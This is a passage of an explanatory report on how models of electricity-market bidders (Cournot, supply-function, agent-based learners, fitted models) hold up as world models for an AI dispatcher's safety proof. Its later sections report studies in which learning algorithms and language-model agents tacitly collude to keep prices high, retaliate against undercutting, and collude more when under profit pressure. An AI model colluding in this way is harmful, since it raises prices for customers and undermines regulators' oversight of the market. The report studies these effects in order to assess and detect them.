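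More price data of the same kind might not settle the matter, because a modeller can adjust the contracts until both models match. The hours with the tightest supply would be more informative, but Willems and colleagues chose a demand range that excluded the highest tenth of observations. Records of what each company offered at every price up to the cap would show directly whether the spare megawatts were on the market.

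## How do agent-based simulators work, and how well do they match real markets?

Cournot and supply function models describe a market in which every company has already found its best offer. An agent-based simulator models how companies might find that offer, or fail to. A modeller writes a program with artificial bidders, called agents, gives each one a rule for choosing offers and a rule for changing them, and runs the market for thousands of rounds. The agents don't have to end up bidding well, which is an advantage given the evidence from Texas, where most companies bid far from their best replies. The drawback is that the modeller has to choose the rules from a great many possibilities.

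### One simulated round

In each round of a simulation, every agent picks an offer, usually with some randomness. The program sorts the offers and clears the market, much as a real operator would. Each agent then receives its profit and adjusts its bidding rule to make profitable offers more likely. Modellers typically run a fixed number of rounds and report an average over the final rounds.

Many simulators use a learning rule that Ido Erev and Alvin Roth based on findings about how people learn. Weidlich and Veit (2008), in *A critical survey of agent-based wholesale electricity market models*, give the formula and several variants. An agent keeps a score, called a propensity, for each of the M offers it could make. When it makes one of these offers and earns a profit of R, the scores change as follows:

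offer it made: new score = (1 − φ) × old score + (1 − ε) × R

every other offer: new score = (1 − φ) × old score + ε × R / (M − 1)

Here φ is the rate at which the agent forgets old results, and ε is the share of the profit credited to offers it didn't make, which keeps it experimenting. The chance that the agent makes a particular offer next round is that offer's score divided by the sum of all the scores.

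In the invented market of section 1, the large company owns 500 MW of gas plant. An agent plays that company and chooses among three offers, while the small firms offer everything at cost. Each of the agent's offers has a score, measured in thousands of pounds, that starts at 10. φ is 0.1 and ε is 0.2. In the first round the agent happens to hold back 90 MW and earns £6,000. The score for that offer becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 13.8, and the other two become 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. In the second round it holds back 150 MW and earns £34,000.

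| Offer | Profit (£000) | Score after round 1 | Score after round 2 | Chance in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 MW | 6 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 19% |
| 90 MW held back | 6 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 25% |
| 150 MW held back | 34 | 9.6 | 35.8 | 56% |

The agent has quickly learned that withholding 150 MW is profitable. But with these settings it would still choose the other two offers in about a quarter of all rounds, however long the simulation ran, whereas a company in an equilibrium model would withhold 150 MW every time.

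The first two rows are more worrying for a safety proof. As section 1 showed, holding back 90 MW doesn't change the price but can leave the grid short when the wind drops. Both offers earn the agent the same profit, so the gap between 19% and 25% exists only because it happened to try one of them first.

### Other learning rules

The Erev–Roth formula has two known weaknesses. First, if an offer earns nothing, every score shrinks by the same proportion, so the agent's chances of choosing each offer don't change and it learns nothing from failing to sell. Second, with some settings the agent never learns at all. For example, with three offers and ε at two-thirds, each offer gets a third of the profit, whichever one the agent made. A modified Roth–Erev rule, common in later simulators, adds a fraction of each unused offer's own score instead of a share of the profit. An offer that earns nothing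 then becomes less likely to be chosen again.

Modellers also differ in how they turn scores into probabilities. Some make the probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. With T at 10, the scores in the table give an 81% probability of withholding 150 MW, instead of 56%.

*Q-learning* replaces the scores with estimates of what each offer is worth in each situation, and moves an estimate part of the way towards the latest result:

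new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation) − old Q(s, a)].

In this formula, s is the situation, a the offer, r the profit, α the step size and γ the weight on future profit. Because the estimates depend on the situation, an agent can learn one offer for slack hours and another for tight ones. It makes the offer with the highest estimate, except in a small share of rounds when it chooses at random. If α is 0.5, γ is zero, all the estimates start at 10 and a tenth of the choices are random, the agent has a 93% chance of withholding 150 MW after the same two rounds.

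So after the same experience in the same market, the chance is 56%, 81% or 93%, depending on the rule. Weidlich and Veit found that hardly any of the papers they surveyed explained the choice of rule.

These methods need a list of possible offers, and for realistic bid curves the list is far too long. A curve with ten steps has ten prices and ten quantities. Even if each could take only ten values, there would be 10^20 combinations before removing the invalid ones. *Policy-gradient* methods avoid the list by using a neural network to produce the whole curve, with some randomness. The training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make profitable curves more likely.

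Repeated learning can also produce tacit coordination, which the static models of section 2 leave out. In one simulation that Weidlich and Veit describe, based loosely on the Australian market, two competing generators learned to keep prices high without any instruction to cooperate. Other modellers warned that simulators may exaggerate this effect because a simulated market repeats under nearly constant conditions. Demand, fuel costs and network limits keep changing in a real market, which makes tacit coordination harder.

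### Five simulators and how their agents decide

The large simulators differ a good deal in how much strategy they contain.

| Simulator | Market simulated | How generators choose their offers |
|---|---|---|
| EMCAS | Illinois | They vary price and quantity, and adjust according to past acceptances and profits |
| AMES | A five-node test grid | Modified Roth–Erev learning over the height and slope of a supply curve |
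| PowerACE | Germany | At variable cost, in the version tested on 2001 prices |
| AMIRIS | Germany and Austria | At cost, plus any mark-up or mark-down that the modeller sets |
| ASSUME | Germany | Neural networks trained with a policy-gradient method |

EMCAS, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, is physically the most detailed of these. *Agent-Based Modeling of Electric Power Markets* (Macal, Thimmapuram and colleagues, 2014) describes a version with 20 generating companies, 237 generating units and 2,522 transmission lines, in which agents tried prices up to 650% above production cost. AMIRIS, from the German Aerospace Center, and the early PowerACE have separate agents for generators, traders and grid operators, but their generators hardly bid strategically. At the other extreme, ASSUME trains its agents to bid strategically. According to *Assessing Long-Term Electricity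 Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2025), it can train hundreds of agents, and the training penalises inefficient actions as well as rewarding profit.

Few simulators let a company keep a working plant off the market. In most of the models that Weidlich and Veit surveyed, agents choose only a price or a mark-up. Generators in AMES learned to bid so far above cost that the bill for running the system roughly tripled, but they always reported their true capacity because the modellers gave them no way to declare a false outage. A verifier using such a simulator as its world model would miss the kind of withholding most likely to cause a blackout. EMCAS is better in this respect because its agents also decide how much capacity to offer.

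### Do the agents reach the outcome that theory predicts?

A modeller can first check a simulator on a market so simple that theory clearly predicts the price. Banal-Estanol and Rupérez Micola (2010) did this in *Are agent-based simulations robust?*, a working paper from Pompeu Fabra University. Identical companies share 100 units of capacity, demand is fixed at 80, production costs nothing and the price cap is 200. With four companies or fewer, each one is pivotal, meaning its rivals can't meet demand without it, and the equilibrium price is the cap. With five or more, any company's rivals can meet demand, and the price should fall to zero. Banal-Estanol and Rupérez Micola varied the number of companies from one to twelve and ran each case 50 times.

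They compared three learning rules. Under Roth–Erev reinforcement learning, a monopolist's price came close to 200, and the price fell as companies entered until there were about five. Under *best response*, where each agent replies to its rivals' latest offers, the price dropped to zero once no company was pivotal. But a monopolist charged only about 140 on average, because the agents chose offers with probabilities proportional to profit instead of always choosing the most profitable one. Under *fictitious play*, where each agent replies to the average of all its rivals' past offers, prices declined slowly and stayed well above zero even with twelve companies. Random offers from the earliest rounds stayed in the average and distorted all later rounds.

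Reinforcement learning matched the theory best overall, but the match depended on the starting point. It was very close when agents began by expecting low offers from their rivals. When every offer was equally likely at the start, the price with many companies stayed at around 40. It rose to about 75 when companies could split their capacity into two blocks with separate prices, and to about 100 with three, where theory predicts zero. Real markets allow such blocks, so making the bid format more realistic took the simulation further from the theory. This might reflect real behavior, since a company can use one block to hold the price up and sell the others at that price, or the agents might have found the harder problem too hard. The simulation alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

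Other checks have also given mixed results. Weidlich and Veit describe a three-company market in which Q-learning agents settled quickly when there was one equilibrium but cycled when there were two. Real supply function markets can have a range of equilibria, as section 2 explained. In a study of England and Wales, agents improved their bid curves on the assumption that rivals would repeat their last offers, and for three equal companies the result was close to the supply function equilibrium. Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues report that, in a comparison with an optimisation model, ASSUME's learning agents were limited in their ability to reach the theoretical equilibrium.

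Agreement with theory can also come from tuning. Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues modelled long-term investment in a simplified Italian power system, and searched extensively for training settings that gave results consistent with competition. This is a sensible way to get a usable model, but it makes the match weak evidence that the agents would have behaved competitively with other settings. They also cite an earlier simulation in which raising the weight on future profit during training moved agents away from the equilibrium and towards higher profits.

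### A flat training curve is not an equilibrium

In most simulations of this kind, the modellers stop when prices and profits level off. Xu, Jing and Pan (2026) argue in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* that this is not enough. In their first experiment, one agent learned to bid against a rival whose offers never changed, so they could calculate the highest profit the agent could earn. The market required prices that never fall from one step of the bid curve to the next, but a neural network may produce them in any order. Modellers usually repair the curve afterwards, for instance by sorting the prices. Many different outputs then become the same bid, which distorts the training algorithm's signal about which change would raise profit. With three common repairs, the agent's profit did level off, but 31–33% below the maximum.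 A new method, which builds the curve from positive increments so that it never needs repair, reduced the gap to about 3%.

When several agents learn at once, there is usually no known maximum to compare their results with. Xu and colleagues instead measured *exploitability*, the most that any one agent could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. They trained ten generators together on a standard test network with 39 connection points, using ten-step bid curves and days divided into 96 quarter-hours. They then froze nine agents, retrained the tenth to earn as much as possible against them, and repeated this for each agent in turn. The largest gain was 1.27% of the agent's profit, or about $2,548 on $201,244, and the average was about 0.20%.

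These figures are encouraging but probably too low. Retraining made six of the ten agents worse off, and one of them lost 2.7%. A true best reply can't do worse than the current strategy, because the agent could just keep that strategy. In these six cases the search failed to find the best reply, and Xu and colleagues recorded the gain as zero. The retraining also used the same algorithm as the original training, so both rounds may have missed the same opportunities. In the simple one-agent market, that algorithm stopped about 3% short of the maximum, which is more than the largest gain it found in the harder market.

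Newbery points out in *The robustness of agent-based models of electricity wholesale markets* that agents that choose only a mark-up may converge to a Nash equilibrium among mark-up strategies, but a company with a more sophisticated strategy might still beat them. Newbery examined two common forms of mark-up pricing and showed that a more sophisticated strategy would not beat either one. A modeller would have to establish this separately for any other form.

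An exact exploitability of zero would show only that no simulated company could gain by changing its strategy alone, given the costs, demand and rules in the program. It would not rule out a gain for two companies that changed together, or show that real companies had found the same equilibrium or any other. Most companies in Texas had not found one. A simulator whose agents all earn within about 1% of their best profit would describe that market poorly, because the median company there captured 15%, although the two studies measured profit differently.

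Exploitability also doesn't measure how much power the operator can call on. In the invented market, the large company earns the same profit whether it prices 150 MW too high to be used or declares it out of service. The two strategies therefore have the same exploitability, but the operator can call on the 150 MW only under the first.

Xu and colleagues saw a related problem in training. Their agent's prices for low levels of output settled early, but its prices for the last part of its capacity kept fluctuating. The operator needs that capacity in a shortage, but the market rarely needed it in training, so changing its price usually made no difference to profit and the agent had little to learn from.

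### How close are simulated prices to real ones?

The four tests below compare simulators with actual markets. *Agent-based simulation of the German electricity markets* (Sensfuß and Genoese) tests PowerACE. *Analyzing interrelated markets in the electricity sector* (Weidlich and Veit, 2008) uses Q-learning agents that trade in the day-ahead and reserve markets and include the cost of carbon allowances in what they learn. *Back-testing the agent-based model AMIRIS for the Austrian day-ahead electricity market* (Nitsch, Schimeczek and Wehrle, 2021) reports the AMIRIS test. *Can agent-based models forecast spot prices in electricity markets?* (Young, Poletti and Browne, 2014) applies a modified Roth–Erev rule to a 19-node version of New Zealand's grid.

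| Test | Prices compared | Result | Adjusted or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerACE, Germany 2001 | Hourly | Correlation 0.70; average €20.76 simulated, €22.76 actual | 53 hours above €90 left out; plant availability adjusted |
| Q-learning agents, Germany 2006 | Hourly, on one Wednesday a month | Close in most seasons, less so in winter | No bids above €100; carbon market adjusted to match average carbon prices |
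| AMIRIS, Austria 2019 | Hourly | Correlation 0.64; average error €8.06 | No strategic bidding |
| Roth–Erev agents, New Zealand | Weekly, at 19 nodes | A close match, by the modellers' account | Water storage taken into account |

All four results concern prices, not offers. They also leave the hours of greatest scarcity largely untested.

Sensfuß and Genoese at first found a low correlation between simulated and actual German prices, which reached €998 in 2001. They attributed the extreme prices to "extensive gaming" and removed the 53 hours above €90, or 0.6% of the year. The correlation then rose to 0.70, so the simulation accounted for about half of the variation in the remaining hours. Removing them was reasonable for checking the data on costs and demand before adding more elaborate bidding, but those 53 hours are the ones that would interest a grid operator most.

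They also set the availability of fossil-fuel plants at 98.5% on weekdays and 93% at weekends, partly by adjusting it until the simulation worked well. Availability directly affects the risk of a shortage. If the simulated prices were wrong because the model left out strategic bidding or something else, adjusting availability could improve the prices but leave the model with the wrong amount of spare capacity.

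In the 2006 German test, Weidlich and Veit ran 7,300 rounds for each sample day, averaged the last 365, and repeated this ten times. They judged the fit from graphs. Simulated prices were close to real ones in summer, spring and autumn. In winter some real prices exceeded €100, which the agents could not reproduce because €100 was the highest bid the program allowed. Raising that ceiling to €150 increased the average simulated price for the year by 31.3%, although costs and demand had not changed. Someone who chose the ceiling to match average prices would therefore be tuning the agents' behaviour.

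In the Austrian test, simulated prices matched actual prices much better on average than hour by hour. The simulated average for 2019 was €40.20 and the actual average was €40.06. When Nitsch and colleagues sorted each set of prices from highest to lowest, the two curves also matched well, but sorting ignores timing, so a simulated price spike in the wrong week still counts as a match. Hour by hour, the average error was €8.06, about a fifth of the average price.

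The root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was €12.06. Predicting the year's actual average price for every hour would have given an error of €13.09, so the simulation was only 8% better on this measure. AMIRIS did better in Germany, where Nitsch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 from an earlier study.

The Austrian simulation missed a run of high prices in late January. Nitsch and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of strategic bids and start-up costs, and to the way it ran the country's pumped-storage plants. A single agent controlled all of them, with perfect knowledge of the coming week, and used them to minimise the cost of the whole system. Real owners don't have that foresight or that motive, so a proof that relied on such an agent would overestimate how much storage would help when supply is tight. Nitsch and colleagues then tried a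 storage agent that maximised its own profit. It matched one day in April more closely, but the correlation over the year fell significantly because a single owner of all the storage had far too much market power.

Young and colleagues report the most promising result for agents that learn, since their model stayed close to weekly prices at 19 places. Their agents also exploited their position when a line failure left them with an effective monopoly, and a grid model needs to include this kind of response. However, weekly prices are a coarse test, because an average over 168 hours can hide large errors in the two or three hours when supply was short.

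There is less evidence on how well simulated offers match real ones. Before the developers of EMCAS presented results to regulators in Illinois, industry experts criticised the agents' strategies, and people played the agents' roles in an exercise. Macal and colleagues also checked that the agents discovered "hockey stick" bidding, in which a company offers most of its capacity at a low price and the last part at a very high price. They compared the simulation with California's experience, including the runaway bids that appeared when reserves were low. These checks show that the agents can find a strategy that real companies have used, but not how often companies would use it or how many megawatts they would price that way.

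Weidlich and Veit's survey describes one comparison that did use a real offer curve. Modellers of the England and Wales market compared their simulated supply curve with the real one for a sample day. Except at low demand, the real companies asked for significantly higher prices than the simulated ones. The modellers took the difference as a measure of collusion, because their agents could learn to compete but not to collude. That may be right, and the measure would be useful to a regulator, but in a safety proof the difference would still be an error in the world model.

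### Different rules, same price

A good match with prices is only weak evidence for a learning rule, because very different rules can produce nearly the same prices. In a doctoral thesis described in Weidlich and Veit's survey, Poonsaeng Visudhiphan compared three learning rules in one simulated market and found that the daily rise and fall of demand affected prices much more than the choice of rule did. PowerACE and AMIRIS reached correlations of 0.64 to 0.81 with little or no strategic bidding, presumably because any model that runs cheap plants at night and more expensive ones during the day will reproduce part of the price pattern.

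The market's design adds to the problem because the last offer needed to meet demand sets the price. Agents can change their other offers without affecting the price, as long as they don't change which offer is last. In the market that Banal-Estanol and Rupérez Micola studied, two companies with 50 units each have to meet a demand of 80. If one offers at the price cap of 200 and the other at almost nothing, the price is 200, whichever company makes the high offer.

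An observer who saw only prices could not tell the two cases apart, but a different company owns the 20 spare units in each. If one company owns gas turbines that start in minutes and the other owns coal plants that take hours, the operator could use the spare capacity in an emergency only if it belonged to the gas company.

The choice of rule sometimes affects prices. Fraunholz, Kraft and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced price forecasting in agent-based electricity market simulation*, gave simulated agents different methods of forecasting future prices and found a clear effect on the resulting prices. Price records can therefore rule out some combinations of rules and settings, but not enough to identify a single one, particularly when the modeller can also adjust bid ceilings, plant availability and forecasts.

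### Models learned from real bids

The agents described so far learn from simulated profits rather than real bids. A modeller with bid records can instead fit the agents to what companies actually bid. The simplest way is to predict each company's offer curve directly from demand, fuel prices, wind and its own recent offers. This requires no theory of what the company wants, but without one the model gives little guidance about conditions that are not in the records.

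*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a company's motive from its recorded offers. It searches for a formula under which those offers would have been good choices, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a profit formula and searches for offers that do well under it. The modeller can then use the inferred formula to calculate what the company would do in new conditions.

Several motives may fit the same bids, however. Imagine that a company offers 350 MW at $31.50 when the slope of its residual demand is 100 MW per dollar. By the mark-up rule in section 2, two explanations fit that offer perfectly:

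| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost ($/MWh) | 28 | 31 |
| Output already sold forward (MW) | 0 | 300 |
| Best price for 350 MW if the slope is 100 ($/MWh) | 31.50 | 31.50 |
| Best price for 350 MW if the slope is 20 ($/MWh) | 45.50 | 33.50 |

If rivals' plants fail and the slope falls to 20, explanation A implies a mark-up of $17.50 and explanation B implies $2.50. The company therefore has a strong reason to withhold under A but almost none under B. More records would distinguish the two explanations if the slope varied while the contracts stayed the same, but contracts change too. The records could also reflect motives that no profit formula includes, such as fear of the regulator, which Wolfram suggested in Britain.

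The cognitive-hierarchy model of Texas in section 4 was also learned from bids, and its test on a nuclear plant's outage is a good example of how to test a model on unseen data. Holding back a whole unusual period is a harder test than holding back random hours, because neighbouring hours and days tend to be similar.

A learned model should also be tested against a stronger baseline, one that copies rivals' recent offers. In Texas, companies that responded to their rivals' offers from three days earlier would have earned almost as much as if they had known the current ones. Recent offers were therefore already a very good forecast on ordinary days, at least for making money. A learned model is worth using in a grid proof only if, in the hours when supply is tightest, it predicts the megawatts offered at every price up to the cap better than the copied offers do.

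## Does a model fitted to past bidders still hold when the rules or the bidders change?

Copying rivals' recent offers predicts their next ones well only while those companies' reasons for bidding stay the same. An AI dispatcher could change those reasons, for instance by holding smaller reserves or calling on plants in a different order. Robert Lucas described the general problem in 1976, in an argument about economic policy that economists now call the *Lucas critique*. People adapt when rules change, so a pattern fitted under the old rules may disappear.

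In the invented market of section 1, the large company profited from withholding 150 MW when it had no forward contracts, but not after it had sold 400 MW forward. Suppose a regulator requires that forward sale. The company then offers all 500 MW every year, and a model fitted to those records would predict 500 MW with high confidence. If the regulator drops the requirement, withholding becomes profitable again, and the prediction may be 150 MW too high from the first day.

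Australian coal plants reversed their bidding in a similar way. According to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026), they made far fewer low-priced offers after the cost of coal jumped, made more during a government intervention in coal prices, and cut back again when the intervention ended. A model that predicted offers only from demand and the season would have missed both reversals, but one that included each plant's fuel cost and assumed that its owner wanted a profit could at least have predicted their direction.

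Cournot models, supply function models and simulators whose agents learn from profit are supposed to hold when the rules or the bidders change, because they assume that bidders still seek profit and recalculate the offers under the new conditions. A model that predicts offer curves directly from past ones can't do this, because it doesn't represent the bidders' motive. The cognitive-hierarchy model of Texas can do it in part. It recalculates what a company at each level of reasoning would offer, but assumes that companies stay at their old levels.

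Profit-based models are less robust than this suggests. Modellers often fit some parameters, such as the contract cover in the German models of section 4, to past prices, and companies may sign different contracts under different rules. The new rules may also allow several equilibria, and an equilibrium model leaves out how companies react to the change. Ariel Pakes points out in *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium*, published by the research organisation NBER, that a realistic model of this reaction might indicate which equilibrium they are likely to reach.

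### How long bidders took to settle in a new British market

*Just Starting Out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2018) follows a British electricity market from its first day. The market was for *frequency response*, a service in which the system operator, National Grid, rapidly adjusts a power station's output to keep the grid's frequency close to 50 hertz. Until November 2005, power stations had to provide this service at a fixed price of about £1.75 per megawatt-hour. After that, companies could set a price for each generating unit once a month, and National Grid paid the price they set. National Grid had opposed the change, arguing that it needed the service whatever the price and that companies would take advantage. The average payment doubled within a year.

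Demand for the service and the set of suppliers hardly changed until mid-2009, so bids before then probably changed mostly because suppliers were learning.

| Period | Average price (£/MWh) | Typical size of a bid change (£/MWh) | Model that fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 to February 2007 | Rose from 3.1 to 7.2 | 1 to 3 | None fitted |
| March 2007 to May 2009 | Fell to 4.8 | About 1 | Learning |
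| June 2009 to October 2011 | Between 4.3 and 5.1 | About 0.5 | Learning and equilibrium, about equally |

The market took three and a half to four years to settle. At first some companies experimented, some followed others, and some left their bids unchanged for months. Three large stations bid so high that they priced themselves out of the market. Drax, which became the largest supplier, hired a trader for this market in 2006, and its revenue there more than tripled within a year. Doraszelski and colleagues did not fit a model to this period because the model would have had to explain why companies experimented in such different ways.

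The model for the second period combined two kinds of learning. Companies predicted their rivals' bids from past bids, as in the fictitious play of section 5, and re-estimated each month how strongly National Grid's purchases responded to price. The versions that gave most weight to recent bids worked best. When companies used only last month's bids to predict their rivals' next ones, the model missed the average monthly price by £0.28, compared with £0.53 for an equilibrium model in which companies already understood demand. The learning model's error rose only to £0.31 when it had to predict the whole 27 months from its own earlier predictions, which is a much harder test and closer to what someone planning a new market would need.

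In the last period the errors were £0.15 for learning and £0.17 for equilibrium. Doraszelski and colleagues acknowledge that the good fit for equilibrium may be unsurprising, because they estimated the companies' costs by assuming that the companies' bids in that period were about right on average.

The companies' mistakes also cost them little. Bids by the ten largest suppliers were on average 8–24% away from the most profitable bids in hindsight, but most of these companies lost less than 6% of their profit this way. With so little to gain from a better bid, a company may leave a poor one in place for a long time. Assuming that companies maximize profit therefore predicted their earnings better than their bids, which is a problem for a verifier that needs the bids.

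If a grid operator introduced an AI dispatcher and companies adjusted at this pace, an equilibrium model might be misleading for the first three years before becoming accurate in the fourth. First-year data would also be a poor guide to bidding in the third year. If the operator substantially revised the dispatcher every two years, the market might never settle. Companies that bid every day would complete 42 rounds in six weeks instead of three and a half years, so they could learn faster. Frequent bidding doesn't guarantee faster learning, though, since most companies in Texas were still far from their best replies after more than a year of frequent auctions.

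### Software now writes many of the bids

The clearest figures on automated bidding come from Australia's National Electricity Market, which clears every five minutes. A company fixes ten prices for each unit the day before, and can then move megawatts between those prices until shortly before delivery. The Australian Energy Regulator counted 5.4 million of these *rebids* in 2020 and 73 million, or 200,000 a day, in 2025, and attributes the increase to automated bidding. The count doesn't measure the share of capacity that software controls, because one battery can rebid many times a day.

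In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) used public sources to identify the bidding-software provider for 42 of 52 large batteries. Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic ran about two-thirds of the capacity of those 42. The owner sets limits, such as how much risk to take. The software then forecasts prices, estimates what the stored energy would be worth later in the day, and submits the bids. Eschenbaum infers, without a count of overrides, that owners rarely override the software because the calculation is so complicated.

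This software can revise a bid within minutes of delivery, whereas many of the British companies in 2005 left theirs unchanged for months.

Bidders may bid better after a rule change. In July 2025, the Australian market operator began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region held. Eschenbaum took a random sample of bids from before and after the change, altered each one in several ways, and recalculated the market outcome to see whether the owner would have earned more. Before the change, an alternative energy bid would have earned the owner at least A$1 more in 21.7% of the sampled cases, and at least A$100 more in 13.0%. After the change, those shares were 8.8% and 0.9%.

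These batteries look much closer to maximising profit than the median company in Hortaçsu and Puller's Texas study, although the two studies measured different things. This is encouraging for equilibrium models, but the evidence would be stronger if the comparison covered the same seasons before and after the change. The "before" data run only from April to June. Eschenbaum also left out six days on which very high prices lasted for hours, and a grid operator would most want to know how the software bids on those days.

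The group of bidders is changing quickly too. Installed battery capacity in the market rose from 2.2 to 6.1 gigawatts during 2025, according to ESD News' *Renewables easing wholesale electricity market pressure*. On the industry website WattClarity, Franz David Schaefer compared the winters of 2025 and 2026 and found that batteries had less capacity waiting for price spikes and more in competitive offers. Revenue for the batteries already operating in winter 2025 fell from $85.4 million to $13.2 million. A model fitted to their bids that winter would have been badly out of date by winter 2026.

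### Can learning bidders keep prices high without an agreement?

A bidder that learns from profit might learn that undercutting its rivals isn't profitable in the long run. AEMC's *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a 2024 staff paper from the commission that makes Australia's electricity market rules, warned that bidding algorithms could come to behave much like a cartel without anyone intending it. The paper also warned that self-learning bidders might increase their profits by pushing the power system to the edges of its safe operating range.

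Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, looked for learned collusion in a simulated grid with seven connection points. Four generators with a combined capacity of 157 MW served a fixed demand of 66, 85 or 96 MW. Each generator chose only the slope of its bid curve, which started at its true marginal cost, and learned from its own profit over 100,000 rounds. The 18 scenarios varied demand, the differences in cost, and whether the power lines had limits. Mark-ups were generally modest without line limits and much higher with them.

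A high mark-up could come from coordination or simply from a generator's position behind a congested line. To tell these apart, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou ran further tests on three of the more suspicious scenarios:

- They forced one generator to take the largest immediate profit available. In two scenarios, its rivals lowered their bids, which cut its profit, and later raised them again.
- They retrained the generators with almost no memory and almost no weight on future profit. The retaliation disappeared, but bids often stayed high, so part of the mark-up must have come from the line limits.
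- They let the generators take turns making best replies, as in section 2, to search for the equilibrium of a single round. In the same two scenarios, the first generators to deviate gained, but profits then generally fell below the level that the learning agents had sustained.

The third scenario failed all three tests, although its prices were also well above cost. An observer with only price records could not have told it apart from the other two. The result is evidence that coordination can emerge, but it cannot be used to estimate how often, because Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose the scenarios because they looked suspicious. They also measured mark-ups against offers at cost and did not solve for the one-round equilibrium exactly.

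The simpler market of Banal-Estanol and Rupérez Micola in section 5 does have an exact equilibrium benchmark, and some of their reinforcement-learning agents kept prices well above it. Those agents may have learned badly rather than learned to coordinate. Prices above equilibrium are a problem for an equilibrium model in both cases, but the remedy differs. More training might correct poor learning, but it might also strengthen coordination.

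An obvious objection to all these experiments is that training would take too long in a real market. A market that clears every five minutes takes 347 days to complete 100,000 rounds, and one that clears once a day takes 274 years. Demand, fuel prices and rivals stayed fixed in the simulation but would change many times over such a period. A company could avoid the wait by training its software in a simulator first. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a study in which collusion broke down when the researchers moved the trained algorithms into a market different from the one used for training.

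The generators were also trained with more information than rival companies would normally have. The algorithm could use information from the whole market to judge each generator's choices, although each generator saw only its own results and the prices across the grid when bidding. Independent companies wouldn't pool their data like that, but a software provider serving several of them might be able to.

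Seredyński and Tsaousoglou defend one of their simplifications, a single adjustable number, by arguing that it makes collusion harder for the agents to discover because they have fewer strategies. This is only partly convincing, since fewer strategies also means fewer ways to undercut a rival, which could make high prices easier to sustain.

Real bidding software may not resemble these learners. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* notes that most of the experiments use Q-learning, and that there is little evidence that companies widely use it to set prices. Fluence told Australian policymakers that the bidding systems in the market, including its own, are fundamentally different from the algorithms in the AEMC staff paper. Fluence has a commercial interest in saying so, but Eschenbaum's description of the software as a forecaster combined with an optimiser broadly supports the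 claim.

Companies could also use language models to bid. Two experiments outside electricity markets suggest that such bidders would be very sensitive to their instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar, patient agents kept prices above the competitive level, and mixing different kinds of agent weakened the effect. When the researchers told the agents to avoid collusion, prices fell below the one-round equilibrium to about $1.03–1.05, close to marginal cost. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five buyers and five sellers traded for 30 rounds. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other or were under pressure to earn more, and less under regulatory oversight.

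For a fitted model, this sensitivity to instructions may be a worse problem than collusion. A company could change its bidding completely by editing one sentence in the instructions, even if its plants, its contracts and the market's rules stayed the same, and the model could not predict the change from past bids.

### When rival companies use the same software

Companies that share a software provider may hold back capacity together even if their software never learns to collude. Eschenbaum tested this on 19 Australian batteries that used Autobidder or Mosaic, in evening hours when some of their power went unsold because it was offered just above the market price. The test lowered the offer price of part of that power to the market price, recalculated the outcome, and compared the owner's gain with the loss to other owners' batteries on the same software.

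Batteries did not make some profitable sales that would have lowered the profits of rivals using the same provider. An owner interested only in its own profit would have made those sales. The estimated weight on those rivals' profits was close to one, as if owners valued a rival's dollar about as much as their own. The effect appeared where the provider ran about 30% to 70% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. It disappeared below 30%, and above 70% there were too few cases with several owners to test.

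Eschenbaum tested several innocent explanations for why the batteries held back. The effect was strongest in bids made in the last 15 minutes, whereas it should have been strongest in bids made long before delivery if the batteries had only misjudged an unforeseeable price. Eschenbaum also replaced the rivals on the same software with 500 sets of similar batteries on other software. None of these sets explained the restraint as well, so it was not a general feature of batteries near the market price.

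A forecasting error shared by one provider's batteries is harder to rule out, because the test relies on Eschenbaum's own estimate of what stored energy was worth. The estimated weight on rivals' profits is also at the top of the range the method allows, so the evidence that batteries held back is stronger than the evidence for the exact weight.

The effect on customers was small, about A$5.5 million a year. Market prices have been falling, and the regulator's *Monitoring performance and analysing trends* lists lower-priced battery output as one reason for the drop in the third quarter of 2026. The unsold power was still on offer, so the operator could have bought it in an emergency.

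The result has a more important implication for equilibrium models. A Cournot or supply function model treats each company as a separate player. Suppose three of the five companies in section 2 use the same software, which maximises their joint profit. With no contracts, the Cournot price rises from $155 to about $205, and the five companies' output falls by about 1,010 MW. A modeller who had the right costs, demand and theory of behaviour, but didn't know about the shared software, would overestimate output by that amount, which is about the output of two large gas plants. In principle, the modeller could correct the error simply by treating the three companies as one.

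Shared errors are harder to repair. If ten equal batteries each have a 5% chance of misjudging the evening and running out of energy too early, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least five run out on the same evening is about 1 in 16,000. If seven of them use one forecast and always make the same mistake, the chance is at least 1 in 20. Each battery is as reliable as before, so an operator who checked them one at a time would not notice the increased risk.

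Australian batteries are not that closely linked, but those that share a provider tend to rebid at similar times. For pairs in the same region with the same provider, the average correlation in rebid timing rose from 0.22 before the July 2025 disclosure to 0.35 after it. For pairs with different providers, it was 0.04 in both periods. Batteries also missed less profit after the disclosure, which makes an equilibrium model's account of each battery more accurate. But more synchronised rebidding makes it riskier to treat the batteries as independent. For a proof about shortages, this risk matters more than the gain in accuracy, because a grid can usually cover one battery's mistake but may not be able to cover the same mistake by most of the fleet.

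To account for this, a verifier would need to know which software each company uses and when it changes. Eschenbaum had to assemble this information by hand from company filings and public statements, and could not match ten of the 52 batteries to a provider or observe when an owner switched.

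## How accurate would a model of bidders have to be to support a safety guarantee?

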